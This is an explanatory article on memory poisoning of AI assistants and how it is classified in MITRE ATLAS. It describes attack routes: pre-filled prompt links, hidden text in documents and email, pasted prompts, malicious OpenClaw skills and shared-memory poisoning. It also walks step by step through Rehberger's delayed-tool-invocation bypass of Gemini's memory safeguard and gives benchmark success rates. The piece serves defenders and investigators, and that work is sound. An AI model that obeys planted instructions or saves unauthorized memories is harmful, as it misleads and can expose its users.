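# Memory poisoning of AI assistants and its entry in MITRE ATLAS (AML.T0080)

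## How assistants remember, and what it means to poison a memory

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI assistants that carry information from one conversation into the next. The attacker plants a false fact or an unwanted instruction in what the assistant stores about its user or its work, which then affects later conversations. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as "Memory" (AML.T0080.000), a form of "AI Agent Context Poisoning" (AML.T0080). An assistant here means a product built on a large language model that converses with a user and may act for them. An agent is an assistant that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a file system.

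Suppose a freelance designer asks her assistant to summarize a web page about invoicing software. The page contains a line, invisible to her, that presents a program called Tallow (an invented name) as her preferred choice. The assistant writes a decent summary but also saves a note that she prefers Tallow. Three weeks later she asks which program to use for a new client, and the assistant recommends Tallow as her preference, though she never expressed one. The page isn't part of this second conversation, and the attacker did nothing that day. The example is mild but realistic. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), two Microsoft researchers describe companies that tried much the same thing through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites.

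A language model cannot remember earlier sessions on its own. Its parameters, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while people use it. It produces each response from its context, which is all the text that the surrounding product supplies at that moment, including instructions, messages, documents and recalled memories. This context is lost when the session ends. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, starts with an empty context window. The *Memory overview* for OpenClaw, another agent, states, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". Persistent memory is therefore ordinary stored text, plus software that writes it in one session and puts it back into the context of another. Each stored item, whether a fact, a preference, a summary or a record of a past task, is a memory entry.

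### Kinds of persistent memory

The simplest kind of memory is a list of saved facts and preferences. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept such a list. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. ChatGPT now also saves details unasked when they look useful (OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*). Google's Gemini lets users add entries on a settings page or by asking in a chat (Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Claude saves separate topics during a chat, with or without a request, and can use them as soon as the next conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

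So the user and the model can both write to such a list. An outsider cannot write to it directly, but the model chooses what to save based on its context, which may include a web page that the outsider wrote.

An assistant can recall past chats without keeping a list, because the chats themselves are the record. Claude searches earlier chats using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds matching passages and the system adds them to the context. The user sees the search as a tool call, and it covers either one project or the chats outside projects. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has instead used a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", to read across many conversations and condense them into a picture of the user. The June 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process. As a result, an attacker's text no longer has to look like a request to remember something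 to end up in memory. ChatGPT uses the condensed material only when it seems likely to help with a response.

Agents that work on a computer often keep their memory in files. Claude Code uses two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions for a project and can be shared with a team through source control, the system that tracks changes to the project's code. Claude writes the other kind, called auto memory, based on corrections and preferences it encounters while working. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of an index file, MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. Claude opens the more detailed topic files only when it needs them. A sentence planted near the top of the index is therefore loaded in every session in that project, but the same sentence in a topic file may go unread for months.

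OpenClaw has a similar layout. Its USER.md and MEMORY.md files load at the start of a session, and the dated notes for today and yesterday load when the user opens a new session. The agent writes these files as it works, and a background sweep moves selected material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can get the same arrangement from a memory tool. Anthropic says Claude uses the tool to check a directory before starting a task and to create, edit or delete files there.

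Searchable stores of past tasks grow as the assistant works. OpenClaw's search tool covers the daily notes and, if the owner turns on session indexing, the transcripts of earlier sessions. It matches both meaning and exact words. Today's and yesterday's notes load with each new session, but older notes and past transcripts enter the context only when the agent or the software around it looks them up. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory by content, and two of its types are stores of this kind. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out. Procedural memory contains reusable sequences of steps, such as the "skills" that the agent Hermes composes from tasks it has completed. The paper rates procedures as the more dangerous target because an agent follows a procedure step by step, whereas a stored fact only informs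 its reasoning.

### Write, retrieval and use

All these designs go through the same cycle, and Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, give it a compact notation. With R for the recall step, it runs:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = R(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, and M₀ is empty. Before session t, the system runs R, which takes the existing memory and the user's request xₜ and returns the recalled text cₜ. It then joins cₜ to the request, and the model works from both. τₜ is everything that happens in the session: the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool outputs, and the final response. The update U turns the old memory and τₜ into the new memory Mₜ.

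In the designer's first session, τ₁ contains her request, the full text of the page with its hidden line, and the summary. U condenses this into a short note about her taste in software, and storing that note is the write. Unless the system also stores provenance, a record of where the entry came from and who or what caused it, M₁ now contains a statement about the user that looks exactly like one she made herself.

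Sessions 2 to 8 concern fonts and a late train, and R returns nothing about invoicing. In session 9 she asks her question. The words of x₉ match the note, so R puts the note into c₉, which completes the retrieval stage. In the last stage, use, the model recommends Tallow on the basis of the note. Giorgio Severi, of Microsoft's AI Red Team, argued on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that an agent at this point has no reliable way to tell planted content from harmless content.

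The attack can fail at any of the three stages, so a high success rate at one can be misleading about the attack as a whole. Yang and colleagues planted an instruction in a tool's output and followed it through five memory systems, using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. Graphiti, which stores memory as a graph of entities and relations, saved at least a fragment of the planted text in 98% of runs. It returned the text in 33% of later sessions, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about 8%. In one run on banking tasks, for example, Graphiti stored the text word for word in its record of the session, but its search returns extracted relations, and the instruction was not among them.

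τ₉ includes the assistant's own recommendation of Tallow, so the next update may store a second entry, such as that the designer is considering Tallow for client work. That entry would come from a real conversation with her, and deleting the first note would not remove it.

Second, real products can recall and write memories during a session, whereas the equations put recall before it and the write after it. Claude saves topics mid-chat. OpenClaw's search tool can fetch a memory halfway through a task, and OpenClaw prompts the agent to save notes just before compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation into a summary. Someone reconstructing an incident therefore can't assume that a write happened when the session closed.

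The trigger for a memory write also varies. Dash and colleagues count four: an explicit instruction to store something; a standing policy in the system prompt (the operator's permanent instructions to the model); compaction; and a completed task that the agent turns into a procedure. Only an explicit instruction fixes the wording of the entry. With the other three, the model infers what to keep, so a planted claim may enter memory as a paraphrase that shares few words with the page it came from.

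### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store an unauthorized fact or instruction that influences later sessions.

Whether a memory was authorized is a better test of poisoning than whether it is true. An attacker's bank details may be accurate and still not belong among a company's payment preferences. Intent also matters, so a wrong birthday stored because the assistant misunderstood its user is an error rather than an attack.

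Researchers disagree about when an attack has succeeded. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the memory store contains the target instruction or a paraphrase of it, although they list later retrieval among the attacker's objectives. Yang and colleagues measure storage and retrieval separately and judge attack success only by what the agent does. The definition above follows Yang and colleagues, but a responder who finds a malicious entry that no session has used yet should still remove it.

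The two attacks often occur together, with injection used to deliver the poisoned memory. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context. According to Microsoft, memory also lets an attacker prepare an attack in stages instead of having to succeed within a single prompt.

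Memory poisoning does not always need an injection, though. A page can state an invented fact in neutral prose, and an assistant whose policy is to save relevant information may store it. Dash and colleagues call these weak-signal attacks. They contain no commands, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has nothing to detect.

### Training data, document collections and single sessions

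In training-data poisoning, an attacker places material in the data a model learns from. This changes the model's parameters, so everyone who uses the model is exposed. Memory poisoning does not change the parameters, and it affects only people whose assistant reads the poisoned memory store. That is usually one person, but it can be many if several agents share a memory. An operator can delete a poisoned memory entry but has to retrain the model to correct its parameters.

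A poisoned memory could in principle also become training data. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, but by default it does not train on content from its business and education workspaces. Poisoning a model this way would be a second attack with its own conditions for success, and the memory poisoning would not depend on it.

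Poisoning a document collection changes a source that the assistant consults, such as a company wiki or a folder of manuals. Yang and colleagues trace early work on attacks of this kind to fixed collections of documents. The retrieval step can be technically identical in memory poisoning, but the assistant writes the harmful entry itself, whereas in document poisoning the attacker edits or adds a document. A claim from a stranger's page is then stored as if it were something the assistant knew about its user.

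Current products blur this border more than any other. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail, and Google lets Gemini personalize a chat from connected apps. A hostile email can then influence a response through a feature labelled "memory" even though the assistant has stored nothing. Similarly, if someone slips a bad instruction into a project's shared CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code will load it in every session, although no assistant wrote it. Under the definition used here, that file is a poisoned document that behaves like a poisoned memory. It would be memory poisoning if a web page induced Claude to add the instruction itself.

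An ordinary prompt injection ends with its session because closing the chat discards the context. To affect a later chat, the attacker has to get the text in front of the model again. But people return to the same chat thread for weeks, and injected text can stay in its context the whole time, even without a memory feature. This is why the wider ATLAS category covers threads as well as stored memory. If an assistant can search past chats, injected text can also come back from a closed conversation.

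Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack in which an assistant reads hidden instructions in a shared document but does not act on them at first. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's content to its memory. For this to happen, something must already have carried the document's text from the first conversation into the second, so an investigator who looks only at the session in which the write occurred will miss where the attack began.

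## Tracing how a false memory gets in

An investigator who finds a false memory works backwards from the stored entry to the text that caused it, while a reviewer trying to prevent one works forwards from the text the assistant might read to the entry it could store. Both have to list everything the assistant reads, find out what can make it write to memory, and check whether the user would see and approve the change.

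The list of inputs is usually longer than the owner expects. It includes web pages, files, email, calendar invitations, support tickets, chat messages, tool output and the instruction files of add-ons. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) reproduces the summary of a study in which researchers attacked Gemini-powered assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios in five classes, including permanent memory poisoning. The reviewer should note next to each input who can put text there, since anyone can send an invitation or leave a comment under a news article.

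To learn what triggers a memory write, an investigator can start with the product's documentation, which should make clear whether the assistant writes only on request or also on its own. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on attacks through social media posts, distinguishes the path that brings the biased content to whatever writes the memory from the path that brings the instruction to keep it. These paths can differ. For example, a button on a website may contain the instruction to remember a company, while the flattering description of the company is on the page itself, so an investigator who finds only the description has missed the instruction.

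The last question is whether the user saw and approved the write. A notice that appears after the assistant has saved something lets her undo the write, but it doesn't mean she approved it. A background process may give her even less chance to step in. Inspecting the memory later doesn't always help either. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw stores scraped web text, the user's own commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels and no expiry.

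In the designer's case, the input was a stranger's web page, the model's own judgment triggered the save, and nobody asked her to approve anything, so no step blocked the false memory.

### Links that fill in the prompt

Most major assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt, according to Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, published in February 2026. The attacker writes a prompt that asks for something useful, such as a summary, and also asks the assistant to remember something. The attacker puts this prompt into a link to the assistant's real website and places the link behind a button or in an email. When a user clicks the link, the assistant opens in the user's account with the prompt already in the input box.

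If the product submits the prompt automatically, the model receives the attacker's words as the user's own message. A safeguard that treats web pages as untrusted but user messages as trusted won't catch the request.

ChatGPT's web version once worked this way. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes how it inserted the prompt from a link and submitted it without confirmation. The link could also select the model and switch on web search, so one click could send ChatGPT to a page with further instructions. Tenable, a security company, reported this on 15 April 2025. OpenAI told Tenable on 30 April that all users had a fix, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic submission, based on a browser header that indicates whether a request came from another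 site.

Without automatic submission, a person has to submit the request, but this adds little protection. Someone who clicked a button for a summary expects to see a request for one and may well press enter without reading to the end.

### Hidden text in documents, web pages and email

To plant a false memory such as the Tallow note, an attacker places text in a file, page or message and waits for someone to ask an assistant about it. The model then either follows instructions in the text and calls its memory tool, or saves the text as a useful fact under its normal policy.

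An attacker may need only the ability to send the victim an email. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that plants a dormant memory entry through a single untrusted tool call, such as one that opens a crafted email. The entry becomes active only when the user later discusses a sensitive topic such as finance.

Separating the part of a system that browses from the part that remembers does not always keep false memories out. When Tenable tested ChatGPT, a second model, SearchGPT, read web pages and had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how the researchers got around this by having SearchGPT include instructions in the text it returned to ChatGPT, which then followed them. They could add memories and extract existing ones. The attacker didn't need to own a website, since a comment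 on a popular article was enough. The list of inputs therefore has to include what one model passes to another, even when both belong to the same product.

### Prompts that users paste and add-ons that they install

People share long prompts on forums and social media, and an attacker can post one that works as promised but also contains an instruction to save something to memory. The user copies the whole prompt and sends it. As with a pre-filled link, the model receives the text as the user's own message, but a vendor cannot fix this by blocking automatic submission, because the user submits the prompt manually. Microsoft lists pasted prompts as an entry route, but all the attempts in its field study used links.

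Attackers use similar persuasion to get people to install add-ons. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, chief executive of Vectorize, names plugins, skills and tool connections as the likely ways in. People connect things that look valuable without reading them thoroughly. He expects attackers to target newcomers to programming with offers that are too good to be true.

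VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) examines "devinism", a published OpenClaw skill whose installation script adds reminders directly to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs. The skill's author presents it as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". VirusTotal warns that deleting the skill's folder may leave the added lines in place.

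A script writes those lines without the assistant's involvement. Like a bad instruction in a shared CLAUDE.md file, this is a poisoned document that behaves like a poisoned memory. An investigator still has to look for it, because a search of old conversations will never reveal the source, though the record of what the owner installed might.

### Ordinary questions to a shared memory

Some agents serve many people from one memory. They save each completed task as an example and look up similar examples when a new request arrives. An attacker with a normal account can poison this memory by asking questions, without opening the memory store or sending the victim anything. The attacker words the questions so that the agent's saved records connect a certain kind of request with a wrong step. When another user makes that kind of request, the search returns the attacker's records and the model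 copies the wrong step.

The best-known version is MINJA, short for Memory INJection Attack. Red Sky Alliance's *MINJA* reports injection success above 95% and attack success above 70% across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The same article cites a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, which notes that those results came from idealized conditions. Given those conditions and the age of the models, the percentages can't be assumed to apply to a current product, but the attack route depends more on the design of the memory than on the model.

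This route does not exist in a personal assistant that keeps a separate memory for each account. For a company's help-desk agent, it may be the first route to check, and the list of inputs then has to include other users' past requests.

### Rehberger's tests of ChatGPT and Gemini

The security researcher Johann Rehberger ran the best-known early tests of these routes on two commercial products. Both products have since changed, but the tests show how a vendor can close one route and leave a related one open.

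Rehberger tested ChatGPT in 2024, soon after it gained a memory. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, covers three ways for a stranger's text to enter a chat. One is through files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, which ChatGPT had just become able to open. When Rehberger referred to a Google document that contained instructions, ChatGPT saved every bullet point as a separate memory and used the memories in a new chat. Instructions in an uploaded image also led ChatGPT to save memories. Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

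Browsing was harder to exploit, because ChatGPT read Rehberger's web page but at first refused to use its memory tool. He got past the refusal at least two or three times with a page that asked for both a picture and a memory. Instructions meant to take effect after a later message also worked sometimes, but not reliably. He concluded that no fixed rule in the software barred the memory tool after browsing, and that the mitigation possibly existed only in the language model itself.

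The user's main protection was a "Memory updated" notice at the top of the response, which she could click to see what had changed. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) recounts that he sent a second report a month later, with a demonstration of lasting data theft. Techzine reported that Google and other developers restricted changes to long-term memory after the ChatGPT demonstrations.

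Rehberger then found a way around Google's restriction, which he published in February 2025. Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it processed untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how he separated the two events:

1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary.
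2. Hidden instructions in the document make Gemini add a conditional request to the summary: if the user replies with a certain word, save certain facts about her.
3. The summary ends with a friendly question about whether she would like to learn more.
4. She answers. The trigger words are "yes", "sure" and "no", so almost any short answer will do.
5. Gemini takes the request for hers and saves the false facts.

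The user sent a message just before the write, so a safeguard that checks only for a recent user message would allow it. But she had agreed only to hear more about Einstein, not to change the assistant's memory. A useful approval step has to show her the proposed memory entry.

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying trick. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The likelihood rating is defensible, since the victim has to open a hostile document and keep chatting. The impact depends on what the memory entry contains and what the assistant is allowed to do, and we can learn little about either from a false nickname.

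Public information on whether these attacks still work is patchy. Rehberger promised to amend his Gemini post if Google fixed the problem, but he hasn't amended it, so it is unclear whether the attack still works. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and techniques affecting ChatGPT, including ways to inject memories. SecurityWeek reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had patched some of them but that some still worked against GPT-5. Another attack, which the security company Radware named ZombieAgent, could store a malicious command in ChatGPT's memory, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025.

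OpenAI has since rebuilt the memory system, so earlier successful attacks and patches don't establish how the June 2026 version behaves. A reviewer has to test the current product.

### Microsoft's count of real attempts

Researchers have shown that false memories can be planted in AI assistants. To learn whether anyone does this in practice, Microsoft reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. It identified about 50 distinct prompts written to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and food.

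The prompts typically asked the assistant to summarize a page and to remember the site as a trusted source. The most aggressive contained whole passages of marketing copy, with product features and selling points. Several promoted health or financial sites, one promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website, and one came from a security vendor. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons or share links, and some of the links also arrived by email.

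Microsoft found a real business behind the links in every case, and no criminal groups. It traced the practice to ready-made tools, including CiteMET, a free code package for adding such buttons to a website. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Website plugins do the same job for owners who don't write code. Some of these companies may have thought of the practice as search optimization. Whatever their motive, the user asked for a summary and did not authorize a lasting preference.

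These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text, or how many later answers changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot. Microsoft's story of an executive who commits millions to a vendor because of a planted memory is hypothetical.

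The count could understate how common the practice is, because email traffic includes only the links that somebody mailed and may miss buttons that visitors click on websites. Microsoft also doesn't say how many links it reviewed, so the 50 prompts can't be converted into a rate. They do show that dozens of companies independently found the method worth trying.

Secondary accounts already report these numbers less precisely. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public AI incident monitor, has a machine-written summary that gives the figure as over 50 companies. It also classifies the case as realized harm because Microsoft tracked actual attempts. But an attempt to write a memory may fail, and even a successful one causes harm only if it changes an answer.

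### Evidence of use by attackers

In November 2026 the trade press still described memory poisoning as a technique used mainly by researchers. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use it widely, so organizations have time to prepare.

This fits Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals and spies, but not if it includes anyone who plants an unauthorized memory, because that was already happening outside the laboratory by February 2026. Kasabji also gives a reason to be cautious about the lack of reported cases. The attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account, so ordinary security tools may have nothing to detect.

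The closest thing to a later incident involves OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, identifies 49 as likely malicious and says one of them, "wake-up-skill", poisons the agent's memory with content the attacker controls. VirusTotal examined what seems to be the same skill under the name "wake-up". The skill tells agents to spread it to others and installs a file that they process every four hours, which lets its operator send new instructions. VirusTotal thought the current content looked like an art project or a social experiment, but called the mechanism dangerous. Neither source names a victim.

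Other reports from 2026 describe what could happen. A warning from the security vendor Forcepoint prompted the IT Pro article. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Forcepoint's Faizan calls persistent memory poisoning "an emerging attack class". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* presents the same work as a threat model. A research paper by Dash and colleagues overstates the record by listing Rehberger's Gemini work among "real-world incidents", because he attacked his own account.

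On this evidence, commercial promotion through pre-filled links is common enough to plan for. Criminal use is plausible, but these reports include no confirmed case.

### Write channels and weaknesses

In a 2026 workshop paper, Dash and colleagues explain why so many different inputs can produce the same kind of false entry. They assume an outside attacker who can place text where an agent will read it but cannot open the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user. These assumptions cover hostile documents and pages but not memories shared between users. They also exclude pre-filled links, because the attacker cannot pose as the user.

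The researchers treat the four triggers for a memory write as channels: an explicit instruction, a standing policy, compaction and a completed task. They identify nine weaknesses that let an outsider exploit these channels:

| Where it lies | Weakness | Write channels it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot reliably tell instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | Loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
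| System prompt | Vague rules about what to save | Standing policy |
| System prompt | Compaction takes no account of the source | Compaction |
| Software | No check between the decision to write and storage | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Software | Trusted and untrusted text share one context | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Software | Long outside text can bring on compaction | Compaction |
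| Software | No check on new procedures | Completed task |
| Software | Self-improvement builds on a poisoned procedure | Completed task |

The last weakness can make an attack stronger over time. An agent that refines its own procedures treats a step that ran without error as a good step. If an attacker's step runs without error, the agent keeps it in later revisions, and other steps may start to depend on its output.

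Dash and colleagues did not remove the weaknesses one at a time to see how much each contributes, so the table works best as a checklist for the second question of the tracing procedure. For instance, if a product never creates procedures from tasks, two of the rows do not apply.

### Six kinds of attack in MPBench

The same researchers built a benchmark, MPBench, around six classes of attack. Three give detectable signals in the text:

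- **Explicit command insertion** tells the assistant outright to remember something.
- **Conditional command insertion** waits for an ordinary reply, as Rehberger's Gemini attack did.
- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** repeats a claim in different words until the summary treats it as important.

The other classes contain no command and look like normal material:

- **Policy-conformant fact injection** states something false in neutral prose.
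- **False precedent insertion** supplies an invented record of a successful task, which the agent stores as experience.
- **Skill-procedure insertion** slips a harmful step into a task that the agent then saves as a procedure.

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases, 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. The attack cases cover files, web browsing, email, calendars, Slack messages, scripts and skills. The benchmark also has 2,997 harmless cases to measure false alarms. In each attack case, the agent performs a task that involves the planted text. A language model acting as judge then checks whether the memory store contains the target instruction or a paraphrase. In a separate session, the agent gets a related request, and the judge checks whether its response reflects the instruction.

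Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the instruction is stored, so their attack success rate measures only storage. Their retrieval success rate is the share of those stored instructions that changed a later response, so it covers both retrieval and use. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which the instruction was stored and later changed a response. This share is in the "both" columns below, which are additions to the published figures.

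| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used, once stored | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used, once stored | Hermes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Neutral false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
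| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

Averaged over the classes, about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw succeeded at every stage, compared with about 43% on Hermes. The two agents look much more alike on storage rates alone, which were 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. On OpenClaw, conditional commands were stored nearly four times as often as explicit ones, but the two types succeeded at every stage at almost the same rate.

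Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to poison. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present whether or not anyone searches for it. The researchers say OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool, but OpenClaw's documentation describes MEMORY.md as loading at the start of a session. An entry that reaches that file in a current installation could therefore be more dangerous than OpenClaw's low figures suggest.

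The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on two agents that differ in many ways, both running one model, GPT-OSS-120B. A firmer test would change only the write policy, or only the retrieval method, within the same agent. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also gave the agent the hostile text directly, in a block marked as untrusted external data, whereas a real agent would fetch it with a tool. That label may have made the attacks less successful than they would be in practice.

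They also tested whether prompt-injection filters would stop the text before it reached memory. PromptArmor, the best of the four, flagged 67.67% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. It caught 84.44% of the attacks with detectable signals but only 42.50% of the others. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. A reviewer therefore can't rule out an input just because a filter of this kind screens it.

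A real user's memory also holds more than a test account's. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their attacks after loading harmless conversation history into five memory systems, and retrieval of the planted text fell in all of them. With A-MEM, one of the five, the planted text still entered memory in 97.58% of runs, but later sessions retrieved it in 37.98% and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8.06%. Older memories compete with the false one when the assistant searches, but they did little to stop it from being stored.

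## Classifying an incident in MITRE ATLAS

Once an investigator knows how a false memory got in, she can classify the attack using *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, from the American non-profit research organization MITRE. ATLAS gives each method of attack a name, a definition and a code. If two companies describe the same kind of false memory in different words but both write AML.T0080.000 in their incident reports, a search for that code will find both reports. Investigators can also use the code to find known examples and possible defences. The code doesn't measure harm or prove that an attack succeeded.

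### How ATLAS is organized

A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one point in an attack. ATLAS has 16 tactics, and the most relevant to memory poisoning is Persistence, which means keeping a foothold through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. A technique is a method of achieving the tactic's goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of that method.

A case study breaks one attack into steps. For each step, MITRE records the technique, the tactic it served, the next step and a short account of what happened. MITRE also labels each case study an Incident or an Exercise. The Exercise label usually means that researchers carried out the attack. A mitigation is a defence that may help against particular techniques.

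The letters after "AML" show the kind of record: TA for a tactic, T for a technique, M for a mitigation and CS for a case study. A sub-technique's code adds three digits to its parent's code, starting from 000. AML.T0080.000 is therefore the first sub-technique of AML.T0080, not the parent itself.

MITRE has an older catalogue, ATT&CK, for attacks on conventional computer systems. Many ATLAS entries list a counterpart there, but AML.T0080 has none. Attacks on assistants often include ordinary steps, such as getting someone to click a link, so an incident report may need codes from both catalogues.

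### AI Agent Context Poisoning and its two forms

AML.T0080, "AI Agent Context Poisoning", covers attempts to influence an agent's responses or actions by manipulating the context that its language model uses. According to MITRE, this lets the attacker change the agent's behaviour persistently. There is one sub-technique for getting the model to add instructions or preferences to memory, and another for prompting a model that uses earlier messages in a thread as context.

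"Memory" (AML.T0080.000) covers changes to a model's memory that last into future chat sessions. MITRE describes memory as a "user-specific database" that people control through normal conversation, for instance by asking the assistant to remember a preference. An attacker can therefore add memories through direct or indirect prompt injection. These memories may contain harmful instructions, such as one to leak private conversations, or may promote the attacker's hidden agenda.

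"Thread" (AML.T0080.001) covers malicious instructions that affect the rest of one chat thread. A thread can continue over several sessions, and larger context windows let the instructions last longer. MITRE warns that a shared thread can expose several people. For example, if an agent takes part in a Slack channel, one person's message can influence how the agent later responds to everyone else.

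All three entries date from 30 September 2025, apply to the platforms "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI", and have the maturity grade Demonstrated. Because the platforms include "Generative AI", the code also covers chat assistants that can't act for their users, even though its name mentions only agents.

MITRE developed the entries with Zenity, an AI agent security company. The entries belong to a group of 14 techniques and sub-techniques created on the same date and numbered from AML.T0080 to AML.T0086. Others in the group cover changing an agent's configuration, taking credentials from it and sending data out through its tools.

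People often call AML.T0080 "Memory Poisoning". Microsoft does this in the text of its post on "Summarize with AI" buttons, although the post's table of techniques has the correct name. Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned*, which cites Microsoft's findings, also gives the correct version, AML.T0080.000 ("AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory"). Without the .000 suffix, AML.T0080 could equally mean a poisoned thread, which needs a different investigation.

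Writing the name beside the code helps catch wrong codes. In MITRE's own 2026.07 data, the entry on using stolen session cookies links to "Steal Web Session Cookie" as AML.T0103, which is the code for "Deploy AI Agent". The correct code is AML.T0113.

### A procedure for choosing codes

Most incidents need several codes, because each code describes one step.

1. List the events in order, and separate what the evidence shows from what is a guess.
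2. Find where the attacker's content remained after the first session, and take the matching code from the table below.
3. Add codes for how the content arrived and whether the model followed instructions in it.
4. Add codes for any deliberate delay, cover-up or harm.
5. Write down the ATLAS release.

| Where the content remained | Code | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere; the effect ended with the session | AML.T0051 | LLM Prompt Injection |
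| In what the assistant stores about its user or work | AML.T0080.000 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |
| In a chat thread that stayed in use | AML.T0080.001 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread |
| In a file or setting that configures the agent | AML.T0081 | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| In a source that the agent consults through a tool | AML.T0099 | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
| In documents that a retrieval system indexes | AML.T0070 | RAG Poisoning |
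| In data that trains a model | AML.T0020 | Training Data Poisoning |

More than one row can apply. Content may remain in an email, for instance, after the assistant has copied part of it into memory.

The codes for the designer's false Tallow preference are AML.T0078 (Drive-by Compromise, which includes an agent fetching a hostile web page for its user), AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection) and AML.T0080.000.

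#### Did the model follow an instruction?

AML.T0051 applies if the model followed instructions in the attacker's text. When a page tells an assistant to save something and the assistant does, the incident needs both AML.T0051, for how the attacker influenced the model, and AML.T0080.000, for the lasting result.

A neutral false statement, like the ones Dash and colleagues tested, is harder to classify because it contains no command. If the assistant saves it, AML.T0080.000 still describes the result, but MITRE's definition mentions only prompt injection as the method of attack. The best an investigator can do is use AML.T0080.000, leave out AML.T0051 (prompt injection) and explain why.

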